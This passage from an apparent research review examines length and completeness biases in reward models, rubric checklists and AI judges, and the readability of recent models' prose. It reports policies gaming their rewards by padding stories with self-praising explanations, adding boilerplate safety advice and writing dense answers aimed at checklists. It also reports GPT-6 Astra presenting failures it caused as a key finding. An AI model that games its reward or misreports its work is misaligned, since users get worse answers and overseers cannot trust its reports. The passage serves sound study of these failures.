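| Length only | 351 | 76.5% | 0.32 | 16.9% |
| Length, without repetition | 285 | 81.6% | 0.17 | 20.3% |
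| Length, without repetition, relevant | 305 | 84.8% | 0.13 | 23.2% |
| Separate rules for open and closed questions | 243 | 85.1% | 0.09 | 23.4% |
| StarlingRM-34B | 220 | 85.3% | 0.08 | 29.1% |

Rewarding length alone nearly tripled the length of answers and raised the win rate by a single point. A good deal of the added text was padding, since it was repetitive or off the subject. But relevance on its own also failed to raise StarlingRM's scores reliably, which suggests that the stronger reward model did favour fuller answers, provided they stayed on topic. The policy trained directly on StarlingRM wrote 75% more than the starting model with almost no drop in the share of relevant sentences. (A relevant sentence can still be unnecessary.)

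Kim and Seo measured quality only with another reward model and an AI judge, so they can't show that readers would have found the longer answers better. They do show that the reward for length depends on the question. On closed questions, a policy whose reward distinguished open questions from closed ones got higher StarlingRM scores than a policy rewarded for length on every question.

### Explanations added to creative writing

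In creative writing, a reward model can encourage the policy to pad the end of a story or social media post with a passage explaining how well it meets the request. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured these passages in two models that Alibaba researchers had trained from the same base, Qwen3-32B, mostly on Chinese text.

One model was trained against a standard reward model, which gives each response a single score. The other was trained against a generative reward model, which compares two responses by writing principles suited to the task, critiquing both responses, and then scoring each from 0 to 10.

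| Reward design | Average response length | Average length of added explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 1,872 | 417 |
| Written comparison | 1,292 | 58 |

Jia and colleagues don't give the units. If response length includes the explanation, added explanations account for 359 units of the 580-unit difference in length between the two models, or about 62%. Most of the difference would then be commentary on the writing, which a reader could skip without losing any of the story.

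The two runs also used different training algorithms, so the type of reward model may not be the only cause. Early in training, some responses from the model trained on single scores turned into gibberish, so its average response length may overstate what a working system of the same kind would produce.

Yet this model scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public writing benchmark, while the model trained on written comparisons scored 8.29. On the researchers' own test set, it scored lower than the other model, 2.83 to 3.84. A high benchmark score evidently doesn't guarantee readable text.

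The results were much closer when both methods started from a model that had already learned to write from examples. Human evaluators preferred the model trained on written comparisons in 28 cases and the one trained on single scores in 18, and judged the other 120 about equal. The choice of reward seems to matter most when the policy is most free to drift.

Jia and colleagues also found that the standard reward model predicted preferences better than the generative one, picking the preferred response 64.7% of the time on a test of cultural and creative writing, compared with 57.5%. A reward model can therefore be more accurate on existing answers and still be easier to exploit once the policy produces answers unlike them.

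### Do newer reward models still favour length?

The developers of several recent reward models chose their training data partly to remove the preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models and an older one, which the OpenAssistant project built on the language model DeBERTa.

The experiment used school maths problems, where a solution can be made longer without changing whether it is correct. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution and an incorrect one, averaging about 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then expanded the correct solution to about 477 words. Each reward model had to score the original correct solution above the incorrect one, then do the same with the expanded version. A reward model with no length bias would do equally well both times.

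| Reward model | Correct answer is concise | Correct answer is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the two solutions were of similar length, but chose correctly 84% of the time when the correct one was much longer. It was apparently responding to length rather than to the mathematics. The four newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose, with AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy falling by 25 percentage points. Fein and colleagues describe this as overcorrection, meaning that efforts to remove a bias toward length had introduced a bias against it.

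It is reasonable to mark down a 477-word solution to a school maths problem, but not to score it below a wrong answer. Some of the drop in score may also come from the rewriting, because a fairly small model did it and may have made some explanations harder to follow as well as longer.

Although the newer models sometimes favour short answers, all four tended to give longer answers higher scores on RewardBench 2, a varied set of prompts and answers. Their rank correlations between length and score ranged from 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. These correlations combine answers to different prompts, so they may partly reflect some prompts getting both longer answers and higher scores.

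Training depends on how a reward model ranks several answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues also measured the correlation between reward and length among 64 answers to each of 512 everyday requests from AlpacaEval. It averaged 0.17 for the DeBERTa model, between 0.07 and 0.13 for the three Skywork models, and −0.06 for the AllenAI one. On maths problems, the correlations for the four newer models were all within 0.03 of zero. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues had found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72. They used answers from different models and prompts, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the preference for length seems much weaker in these newer reward models.

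*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) gives a small example of a reward model that favours brevity. Nikulkov, a researcher at Meta, changed how reward models are trained so that the score after each token predicts the score of the finished answer. Readers can then see which words raise or lower the score. One such model, based on Qwen3-32B, scored five answers to "What is the capital of Italy?"

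"Rome" received the highest score. In "It is Rome", the score fell during the first two words and rose sharply when the name of the city appeared. In "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", it fell after "Rome" and partly recovered once the added phrase proved true. The other two answers ended with an error, as in "Rome, GA", and scored lower than "Rome" alone.

One question isn't enough to establish a general preference, and Nikulkov shows the scores only as curves on a graph. But the modified models were about as accurate as ordinary ones on complete answers, so the result is probably not just a side effect of the new training method. The result also fits Kim and Seo's finding that longer answers gain little on closed questions, where one word can be a complete answer.

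These results show that reward models differ in how much they favour length, and that the same model can favour it on one kind of question and not on another. This complicates the explanation that raters like long answers, reward models learn this preference and policies exaggerate it. Policies can also exaggerate a preference for shorter answers. If a reward model scores the shorter of two answers 0.41 points higher, then at β = 0.05 the best policy multiplies the odds of the shorter answer by the same factor of 3,300.

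That could make prose clearer or denser, depending on which short answers score well. "Rome" is short and clear, and the concise maths solutions were ordinary explanations of about 171 words. Neither experiment compared the reward model's scores for a clear answer and a compressed one that made the same points in half the words.

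## Why do checklists and AI judges pay for completeness?

A checklist usually gives the same mark to a clear answer and to a compressed one that makes the same points. If the compressed answer includes one more point, it scores higher. This bias toward completeness comes mostly from what the criteria measure and how the marks are added up. AI judges themselves favor completeness less than the checklists they apply. When researchers ask a judge for an overall preference instead of a list of marks, it often chooses the shorter, less complete answer.

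### From criteria to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* prints the checklist for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis (a dangerous excess of acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total requirement of 780 mEq (a unit of dose) but recommends only about 150 mEq at first. GPT-4o turned that answer into seven criteria, and the researchers gave each criterion label a fixed weight.

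| What the answer should do | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the formula for the total requirement | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommend about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explain why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Show the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Use the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Say what the blood results indicate | Optional | 0.3 |
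| Mention the risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 |

An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the answer's points divided by the total weight, here 5.3. An answer that gives only the recommended dose gets 1.0 point, for a reward of 0.19. A doctor in a hurry might want little else, but every other criterion requires more content, including the pitfall, which penalises an omission.

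The instructions for writing these checklists encourage that pattern. Every pitfall in a medical checklist has to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", so many pitfalls penalize omissions. Conciseness appears only as an example of an optional item, worth 0.3 compared with 1.0 for an essential fact. Pitfalls make up about 13% of the medical criteria, and they seem to have had little effect. A model trained without them scored the same on a medical benchmark, 37.2%.

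That benchmark was HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) counts 5,000 conversations and 262 physicians, who wrote the criteria. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* puts the number of criteria at 48,562, or nearly ten per conversation. Each one carries between −10 and +10 points. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets out, the score is

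$$\frac{\text{points for all the criteria the answer meets, including negative ones}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}$$

with anything below 0 raised to 0. A physician can deduct heavily for a harmful suggestion, but surplus text costs nothing unless a criterion mentions it. Clarity does count for something, because communication is one of the things HealthBench assesses. Completeness counts for more. It accounts for nearly 40% of the criteria and correlates most strongly with the overall score, according to BiopharmaTrend's *OpenAI introduces open benchmark to assess AI performance in realistic healthcare scenarios*.

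Some newer methods add a judgment of the whole answer. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had GPT-5 write the criteria from the prompt alone, before training began. A judge marks each criterion yes, partly or no, worth 1, 0.5 or 0. It also gives the whole answer a mark out of ten, which can reflect coherence and usefulness. Short programs check anything countable, such as a word limit that the user has set. The reward is

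$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

Here *s*<sub>r</sub> is the weighted average of the checklist marks, *s*<sub>c</sub> is the share of programmed checks that the answer passes, and *s*<sub>g</sub> is the whole-answer mark divided by ten. If the prompt contains nothing a program can check, *s*<sub>c</sub> drops out and the divisor becomes 1 + α.

The weight α starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 over 800 training steps, so the whole-answer mark has no influence by the end. Weng and colleagues reason that the answers to a prompt become more alike in overall quality as training goes on, so specific requirements are needed to tell them apart. They didn't test other schedules.

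Developers have good reason to use checklists. In one of Weng and colleagues' experiments, training a small model on the checklist alone raised its score on a writing benchmark by 7.5 points, compared with 2.8 points for training on the whole-answer mark alone.

### Ten equal criteria

Suppose a checklist has ten criteria of equal weight, each asking for one fact. A dense answer states nine of the facts, while a clear answer explains six of them well. The dense answer scores 0.9 and the clear one scores 0.6, so training makes dense answers more common.

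Adding an eleventh criterion for clarity doesn't change the order. Even if only the clear answer meets it, the dense answer still leads by 9 to 7 out of 11. If the clarity criterion has a weight of *w* and each fact has a weight of 1, the scores are

$$\text{dense} = \frac{9}{10+w}, \qquad \text{clear} = \frac{6+w}{10+w}$$

The clear answer wins only if *w* is greater than 3, because it is three facts behind. Clarity would then make up more than 23% of the total weight. If the judge gives the dense answer half credit for clarity, *w* has to exceed 6. If the rubric instead deducts points for obscurity, in the style of HealthBench, the dense answer has to lose more than three points, the same as the original threshold.

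The whole-answer mark used by Weng and colleagues could let the clear answer win early in training. With α at 1, the clear answer needs a lead of more than three marks out of ten, and with α at 0.5 it needs more than six. After step 560, when α drops below 0.3, even a ten-mark lead isn't enough.

A reader may want all nine facts, and one of the three missing from the clear answer could be vital. The policy could also learn to explain all nine clearly, but the checklist doesn't reward it for doing so. An answer with nine facts scores 0.9 however well it explains them, so any limit or penalty on length favours the answer that explains less.

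### Missing, buried and surplus points

A judge can check whether an answer mentions the risk of rapid correction by looking for a sentence about it, but whether that sentence is too hard to understand depends on the reader. The answer earns the same credit whether the risk appears in the opening line or in the middle of the ninth paragraph.

Most checklist criteria reward a response for including something. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examines a 7-billion-parameter model trained against such checklists. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that 90.2% of the weight in those checklists fell on presence criteria, such as stating that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. The share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while it got worse on criteria about leaving things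 out.

Judges' ratings of the answers rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 2.91 for conciseness, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality. Some of the extra material was probably boilerplate. About 8% of the weight went to safety statements, which a model can supply by telling every user to consult a healthcare provider.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also links presence criteria to answers that are longer and make more claims for their length. A checklist may therefore encourage both padding and density, although the evidence is correlational.

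Judges sometimes give credit for points that an answer only hints at. The same researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the judge used in training credited a criterion that three stronger judges all rejected. In 17.9% of them, the answer never stated the required claim and the judge inferred it from context. In another 32.9%, the criterion had two parts and the answer met only one. An answer that leaves out connections could benefit from such mistakes, because the judge fills in what a human reader would have to work out. The weaker of the two judges tested made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one.

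### Do the scores rise with length?

Longer answers tend to score higher when each matched point earns credit. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* compared free-text answers from 15 models with legal experts' answers. Three quarters of its correctness metric is an F1 score, which combines the share of the expert's claims that an answer covers (recall) with the share of the answer's claims that match the expert's (precision).

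Average length and correctness had a rank correlation of 0.78 across the 15 models, but the correlation was only 0.21 across 11,055 individual answers. The gap suggests that much of the higher correlation arises because stronger models write answers that are both more correct and longer. The researchers conclude that longer answers earn credit on the metric for their additional correct content.

They also had a second AI judge check a sample of answers idea by idea. It rated 8.8% of them useful to a practising lawyer, while the human legal team rated 41.8% useful. An answer can evidently miss many of the expected points and still help someone.

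A more direct test is to ask the same model for answers of different lengths. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, and Qwen3.8-Max's from about 820 to 2,500. Both models' scores rose with length, but asking for detail also changes the content, so the result doesn't show that the judge was rewarding extra words.

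*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) separates length from content more successfully. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher with all six judges tested, with median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost identical average scores (0.875 and 0.868), even though Luna wrote about 230 characters per answer and Sonnet about 520. The judges rewarded the criteria an answer covered, whatever its length. This means they did not reward padding, but also that an answer can lose half its words without losing marks, even if those words helped the reader.

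Training on checklists doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a model's average answer fell from 683 tokens to 425 after training on criteria written by people, and to 364 when it was trained instead on the researchers' own reusable criteria. The model's original answers were wordy, so there may have been plenty to cut. The researchers warn that a model giving shorter answers could still exploit the checklist in other ways.

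### HealthBench's charge for length

A later version of the benchmark, HealthBench Professional, adjusts for length. It takes the checklist score *s*, between 0 and 1, and the answer's length in characters, ℓ, and computes

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - 0.0000294 \times (\ell - 2000)$$

Every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 therefore lowers the score by about 2.9 points out of 100, and answers under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. The adjustment can change which model scores higher. In *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol 67.9 to 62.4 before the adjustment but trails it 57.8 to 59.1 afterwards. Those deductions imply that answers averaged about 5,500 characters for Claude Opus 5 and 3,100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

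The length penalty is still small compared with the value of a criterion. If one criterion carries a tenth of the marks, an answer can use up to 3,400 extra characters to meet it and still gain overall. The formula also penalizes explanation and filler equally, so the way to keep every mark with the smallest penalty is to compress.

*MDIA* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents that answers medical questions. Its developers adapted it to this scoring. In their sample of 525 answers, those under 2,000 characters had the lowest average checklist score, 0.47, because they left out required points. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68. The developers told the system to aim for that range and added what they call "density rules". Average length fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789. They don't report whether doctors found the shorter answers easier to use.

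### Is the judge or the checklist responsible?

Researchers have been concerned since at least 2023 that AI judges favour wordy answers. That year, Saito and colleagues wrote about "verbosity bias" in preferences collected from language models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges still tended to prefer filler.

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reward models, shows how such preferences can be passed on. It collected answers of at least 200 tokens. For most tasks, GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria and scored the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed which was better. For mathematics, the preferred answer was the one with the correct solution. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

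| Task | Preferred | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 1,463 | 1,013 | +44% |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 995 | 640 | +55% |
| Chat | 2,286 | 1,719 | +33% |
| Writing | 2,779 | 2,090 | +33% |
| Mathematics | 6,182 | 5,878 | +5% |

The preferred answers were much longer than the rejected ones when AI judges chose them, but hardly longer when the choice was based on correctness. Huang and colleagues caution that this isn't necessarily verbosity bias, since detail is valuable in long answers. The preferred answers also came more often from stronger models, and the tasks differed between the two groups. A reward model still has to score the preferred answers higher to do well on the benchmark, so a developer who selects reward models by their benchmark scores may also be selecting for length.

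AI judges often prefer different answers when they have no checklist to apply. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judges using the checklist preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found a similar split when GPT-5.4 judged both with and without a checklist. A model trained on checklist coverage met more criteria, but on medical questions GPT-5.4 preferred its answers to the original model's only 10.6% of the time.

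Ryu and colleagues describe the usual checklist reward as recall without precision. To measure precision, they split each answer into units of about a sentence and calculate the share that are both correct and necessary. They divide one credit per criterion among the sentences that address it, so repeating a point earns little. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall. Models trained this way covered about as many criteria in answers 2.6 times shorter, and GPT-5.4 preferred their answers to the original model's 68.0% of the time.

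This works against padding, but it may do little about density, because a sentence that addresses several criteria gets credit for each. Suppose the dense answer states its nine facts in five sentences, all necessary. The clear answer uses eight sentences for its six facts, and the judge finds that two of them address no criterion. With equal weight on precision and recall, the dense answer scores 0.95 and the clear one 0.67, so the dense answer's lead is almost as large as before.

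Adding up separate marks may matter more than length itself. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls length "the vehicle, not the cause". Checklist training lowered a separate rating of how appropriate the answers were, and making the answers 42% shorter didn't restore it. Changing the criteria's weights left the rating at 25.3, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model.

Showing the judge the whole checklist and asking for a single overall mark helped in medicine and dialogue. The judge could then weigh one quality against another instead of adding up separate marks. *Rubrics as Rewards* also had its best results with an overall mark. In science the gain was small, at most 3.2 points, possibly because long technical criteria overloaded the judge.

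### Does an AI judge notice dense prose?

If language models can easily process dense paragraphs that people struggle to follow, AI judges may penalise density too little. Training models to write explanations for AI readers would then carry the same risk.

However, language models can overlook problems in long answers. Huang and colleagues inserted false or harmful statements into answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, then tested whether GPT-4o preferred a version with harmless statements in the same places. Its accuracy fell as the answers grew longer and was lowest for statements in the middle. A Skywork reward model handled long answers better but was most accurate for statements near the end. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer judges may be more reliable.

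The experiment varied length while keeping insertions at roughly one per 1,000 tokens, so it didn't test how judges handle compressed sentences. If judges handle compression better than length, they may assess a short, dense answer more easily than a longer, clearer one.

The evidence is stronger that language models misjudge how much effort people need to read a text. In the eye-tracking study of adults reading English, leading models predicted reading ease poorly. Similarly, the judges that credited unstated claims filled gaps in the answers and did not mark the answers down for those gaps. A judge can detect that an answer contains too much and still underestimate how hard its sentences are to read.

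## Has the writing of recent models become harder to read?

Recent models use several constructions that slow readers down, and they use them more often than the content requires. Abstracts written largely by AI also score worse on readability formulas than abstracts written by people. There is less evidence that the writing gets harder to read with each new model, and in the one close comparison of two successive models, the newer one wrote more plainly. All of these findings are based on features of the text, and none of the researchers timed people reading it.

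### What readers object to

By 2026 the style had a nickname, "Claudish", presumably after Anthropic's Claude models. Clark and colleagues cite a University of Waterloo page where experts are asked "What is 'Claudish'?"

Some complaints are about compressed phrases. *When Students Write with AI* (2026), which looks at writing in power electronics courses, gives the example "requirement-to-check-to-decision loop" from an AI-assisted student paper. The reader has to work out how the requirement, the check and the decision are related, because the phrase isn't an established term. The student could have written "engineering design workflow" without losing precision.

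Other complaints are nearly the reverse. *Easy is Overrated* quotes editors of the management journal *Organization Science*, who find that many new submissions feel "weightless" and leave them puzzling over what the words mean. Such prose is hard to read because it has too little content, and a poor readability score doesn't distinguish it from prose that is hard to read because it is dense.

### Six features that slow readers down

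Clark and colleagues looked for six features that earlier experiments had linked to slower or harder reading. The examples below come from the models they tested, and each plainer version shows one way to avoid the feature.

| Feature | Example | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the others check behaviour the old code never reached" (Claude Opus 5.5) | The others check behaviour that the old code never reached. |
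| Stacked nouns | "a horror movie soundtrack generator" (Claude Sonnet 5) | something that makes music for horror films |
| Noun used as a verb | "unusually high inventory, which cushions price spikes" (Claude Opus 5) | There are many homes for sale, so prices jump less. |
| Inanimate subject with a verb for living things | "the exact skills the worksheet hoped to teach" (Claude Opus 5.5) | the skills that the teacher hoped to teach with the worksheet |
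| Long dependency | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you…" (Claude Sonnet 5) | You won't learn anything while the guitar sits in the corner. |
| Rare word pair | "Every behavioral test was verified red" (Claude Opus 5) | I checked that every test failed on the original code. |

In an object relative clause, the noun before the clause is the object of the verb inside it. The old code never reached the behaviour, so "behaviour" is the object of "reached". Without "that" to mark the start of the clause, a reader may briefly read "the old code" as a second thing to check.

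Stacked nouns don't show which words belong together. Clark and colleagues cite the newspaper headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim", which could mean that the squad helps someone bitten by a dog or that it helps a dog bite someone. They count only stacks of three or more nouns.

When a writer uses a noun as a verb, readers have to reclassify a familiar word. An inanimate subject causes a similar problem, because readers use the difference between living and non-living things to work out who is doing what. In a sentence like "the worksheet hoped to help students", readers have to figure out which person did the hoping.

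A dependency is a grammatical link between two words, such as a subject and its verb. In the guitar sentence, eight words separate "guitar" from "teaches", and the reader has to remember the subject until the verb arrives. Long sentences naturally contain longer links, so Clark and colleagues adjusted for sentence length. They sorted sentences into five bands, from 1–5 words to 21–30, and calculated

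$$D = \sum_{b=1}^{5} w_b\,\bar d_b$$

Here *d̄*<sub>b</sub> is the average length of a link in band *b*, and *w*<sub>b</sub> is the share of Wikipedia's links that fall in that band. Two models with the same averages in every band get the same score, even if one writes mostly long sentences. The measure therefore leaves out difficulty that comes from sentence length itself, and it excludes sentences of more than 30 words.

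For rare wording, the researchers counted pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a large reference text. They also measured perplexity, which reflects how hard each word is to predict from the two before it:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_{i-2}, w_{i-1})\right)$$

*N* is the number of words, and *p* is the probability of word *w*<sub>i</sub>, estimated from the reference text. A perplexity of 100 means predicting the next word was, on average, as hard as guessing among 100 equally likely words.

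These features don't always make prose harder to read. The constructions counted include "mirrors" in "This process mirrors real-world challenges" and "the job you hate". Few readers would slow down at either, so a higher count is only an indirect sign of harder prose.

### How the experiment compared models with people

Clark and colleagues tested 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and two Chinese models with downloadable weights (GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5). The other five were small open models from the Llama and Olmo families. They tested no Google models. They collected the text in September and October 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

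| Setting | What the models wrote | Human text for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 120 conversations on 10 topics, by 12 models | Film and television subtitles |
| Coding | 45 sessions on 5 software projects, by 9 models | Stack Exchange posts |
| Essays | 980 essays on 7 school assignments, by 14 models | 2,934 high-scoring essays by US students aged roughly 11 to 18 |

In the chats, another model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) played someone who wanted, for example, to learn the guitar at 40 or get a first dog. In the coding sessions, it played a project owner who had asked for bugs to be found and fixed. The analysis covered what the models told this simulated user, not the code they wrote.

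Film dialogue is a poor match for advice on renting or buying a home, which needs more technical nouns whether a person or a model writes it. The researchers therefore added a second comparison, round-trip translation, which used software to translate each sentence from English into Japanese and back. The result has roughly the same meaning in different words. If it has fewer stacked nouns than the original, the model could have made the same point with fewer of them.

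The weakness of this method is that translation software tends to replace unusual wording with common wording in any text, so some rare word pairs would probably disappear even from clear prose. But the text from the Llama models and the basic Olmo model had few or no extra rare pairs compared with its translations, so the software alone can't explain the larger differences for the frontier models.

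### What the experiment found

The table summarises the results for the nine frontier and near-frontier models.

| Feature | Original text compared with its round-trip translation | Models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pairs and high perplexity | More in all three settings, for almost all models | Higher for all nine models |
| Inanimate subjects | More in all three settings, for most models | Higher for all nine models |
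| Nouns used as verbs | More in all three settings, for most models | No general difference reported |
| Relative clauses without "that" | More in all three settings, for most models | Higher in chat for most models |
| Stacked nouns | More in chat and coding, with little difference in essays | Higher in chat for most models |
| Long dependencies | Longer in chat and coding, but the same or slightly shorter in essays | Longer in chat for most models |

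The models also used fewer relative clauses *with* "that" than the translations did, so they tended to leave out the optional word rather than use more relative clauses of every kind.

The comparisons with people are harder to interpret. For rare wording and inanimate subjects, the only human figures come from the student essays. Models and students wrote on the same assignments, which makes the comparison fairer than one with film subtitles. But schoolchildren have smaller vocabularies than adults, so some of the models' rarer word pairs may just reflect a wider vocabulary. The models still had more rare pairs than the students even though the researchers left in the students' spelling mistakes, which create pairs that the reference text doesn't contain.

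The models' text differed less from its translations in the essays than in chat or coding. Clark and colleagues suggest that a long conversation may lead a model to compress its writing, whereas an essay answers a single prompt. Comparing each model's first reply in a conversation with its twelfth would test this. Another possibility is that a persuasive essay has a familiar form with many good examples in the training data, while a summary of bug fixes doesn't.

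The Olmo family allows a closer look at the effect of training. Its three models all have 7 billion parameters: a base model without post-training, an instruct model trained to follow requests, and a reasoning model. The overuse of rare word pairs grew at each step, and in the reasoning model it was as large as in the frontier models. A model evidently doesn't have to be huge to write this way. (In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues examine whether a penalty on length could be one cause.)

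The Olmo comparison has some flaws. Because of a software problem, the reasoning model ran with different background instructions from the others, which may have affected its style. The base model couldn't hold a conversation, so it appears only in the essay results.

The most direct evidence on whether models are getting harder to read comes from two versions of Claude Opus, and it mostly points towards plainer writing in the newer one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower (plainer) than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons, which used seven measures in each of three settings. In eight of them, the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. The measures are related to one another, so the 21 results aren't independent.

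Experiment 1 therefore supports the claim that recent models' writing is harder to read than it needs to be. It is much weaker evidence that model writing has become harder to read over time. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and its text has fewer of these features, but the version tested is also far smaller than the frontier models, so its age may not be the reason. A better test would give the same prompts to several generations of one company's models.

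More prompts would help too, since each model had only ten chat topics, five coding projects and seven essay assignments, all in English. The experiment also didn't test readers, so it can't show how much any feature slows them down, or whether a confusing phrase becomes clear after they've seen it a few times.

### Submissions to a journal

A longer record comes from academic writing. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), members of the task force on AI use at *Organization Science*, examined 6,957 papers submitted to the journal since January 2021. They used software called Pangram to estimate how much of each abstract AI had written.

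The average Flesch Reading Ease score of the journal's abstracts changed little between 2013 and November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. It then fell steeply, and by January 2026 it was 1.28 standard deviations lower than in January 2021. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average abstract of 2026 would be harder to read than about 90% of those from 2021.

The next table covers submissions since the launch of ChatGPT. A reading ease of 0 is the long-run average, and negative numbers mean harder text.

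| Estimated AI involvement in the abstract | Submissions | Average reading ease | Rejected without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 0.04 | 44% |
| 15–30% | 771 | −0.33 | 39% |
| 30–70% | 717 | −0.61 | 57% |
| Over 70% | 473 | −1.27 | 70% |

The more AI was involved, the harder the abstract was to read by this measure. Abstracts with high AI scores also had more jargon and more abstract nouns such as "operationalization". They improved in other ways, with fewer passive verbs, less hedging and more specific details such as numbers. When readers call writing dense, they mean something close to this combination of specific content and difficult words, although the editors' complaint about "weightless" writing suggests that the details didn't always add much substance.

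Gartenberg and colleagues also used the Fog and SMOG indices, but those depend heavily on long words, as the Flesch formula does, so their agreement adds little evidence. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) is more informative because it splits changes in two readability scores into the parts due to words and to sentences. In the *Organization Science* abstracts, longer words seem to account for at least some of the change. Longer words matter less to a specialist who knows them than to a newcomer.

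Reading ease began to fall soon after the first ChatGPT was released, well before the reasoning models of 2025 and the complaints of 2026. The newest models are therefore not the only ones that write difficult academic prose.

It may still have become worse. According to *Easy is Overrated*, the share of submissions with minimal AI use has fallen to nearly 30%. Suppose that all the others were in the most AI-written group. With the group averages in the table, overall reading ease would be

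$$0.3 \times 0.04 + 0.7 \times (-1.27) \approx -0.88$$

That drop is still too small to explain the full 1.28, and in reality many of those papers had only moderate AI involvement. Either January 2021 was an unusually readable month, or abstracts within the groups have become harder to read over time. The second explanation would fit a decline in the models' writing, but the averages can't show whether there was one because they pool more than three years of submissions.

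Authors also affect these figures through what they ask for, how much they revise and whether they use AI at all. Newcomers to the journal and research teams at institutions outside English-speaking countries were the most likely to use AI for writing. AI-assisted submissions also rose more at business schools that had responded strongly to an earlier ranking based on publication counts. The people submitting papers were changing along with their tools, so some of the fall in reading ease could have happened even if the models had written as well as their users.

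Editors were apparently responding mostly to weaknesses that the readability formula doesn't measure, and the rejection rates don't show that they were objecting to the prose. After allowing for the editor, the date, the authors' location and AI use, abstracts that were one standard deviation easier to read were rejected at the first screening only 2.3 percentage points less often. Going from no AI involvement to complete involvement raised the rejection rate by about 19 points.

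### Choosing what matters

A text can have simple sentences and still be hard to use if the writer includes too much or stresses the wrong things. Neither the Flesch formula nor the features Clark and colleagues counted would reveal these problems.

The research group Epoch AI came across the problem when it tested whether models could do its own staff's work. Its October 2026 round gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The work was marked against the standards Epoch applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average.

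One task was to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many earlier examples to follow. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart with too much information to make its point, while a human designer produced a simple one. The model's chart seems to have lost clarity by including so much, like an answer written to meet every item on a checklist.

GPT-6 Astra made a different mistake in a pilot experiment, where it set the token limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Clearer sentences wouldn't have helped the reader, because the main point was wrong.

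Newer models also fell short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the employee standard. These tests are a useful check on the counts of words and clauses because people judged finished work. But they cover one organisation's tasks, and the scores combine communication with coding, analysis and research judgment. The tests don't show whether models are getting worse at selecting information or were ever good at it.

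### What developers have reported

Anthropic wrote on its launch page that testers had found Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 clearer than earlier Fable and Mythos models (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

The quoted statement includes no figure or description of how the testers judged clarity, and it comes from the company selling the models. Still, it agrees with the independent comparison of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Clark and colleagues tested the original Fable 5, so running their prompts through Fable 5.2 would show whether its wording has become plainer too.

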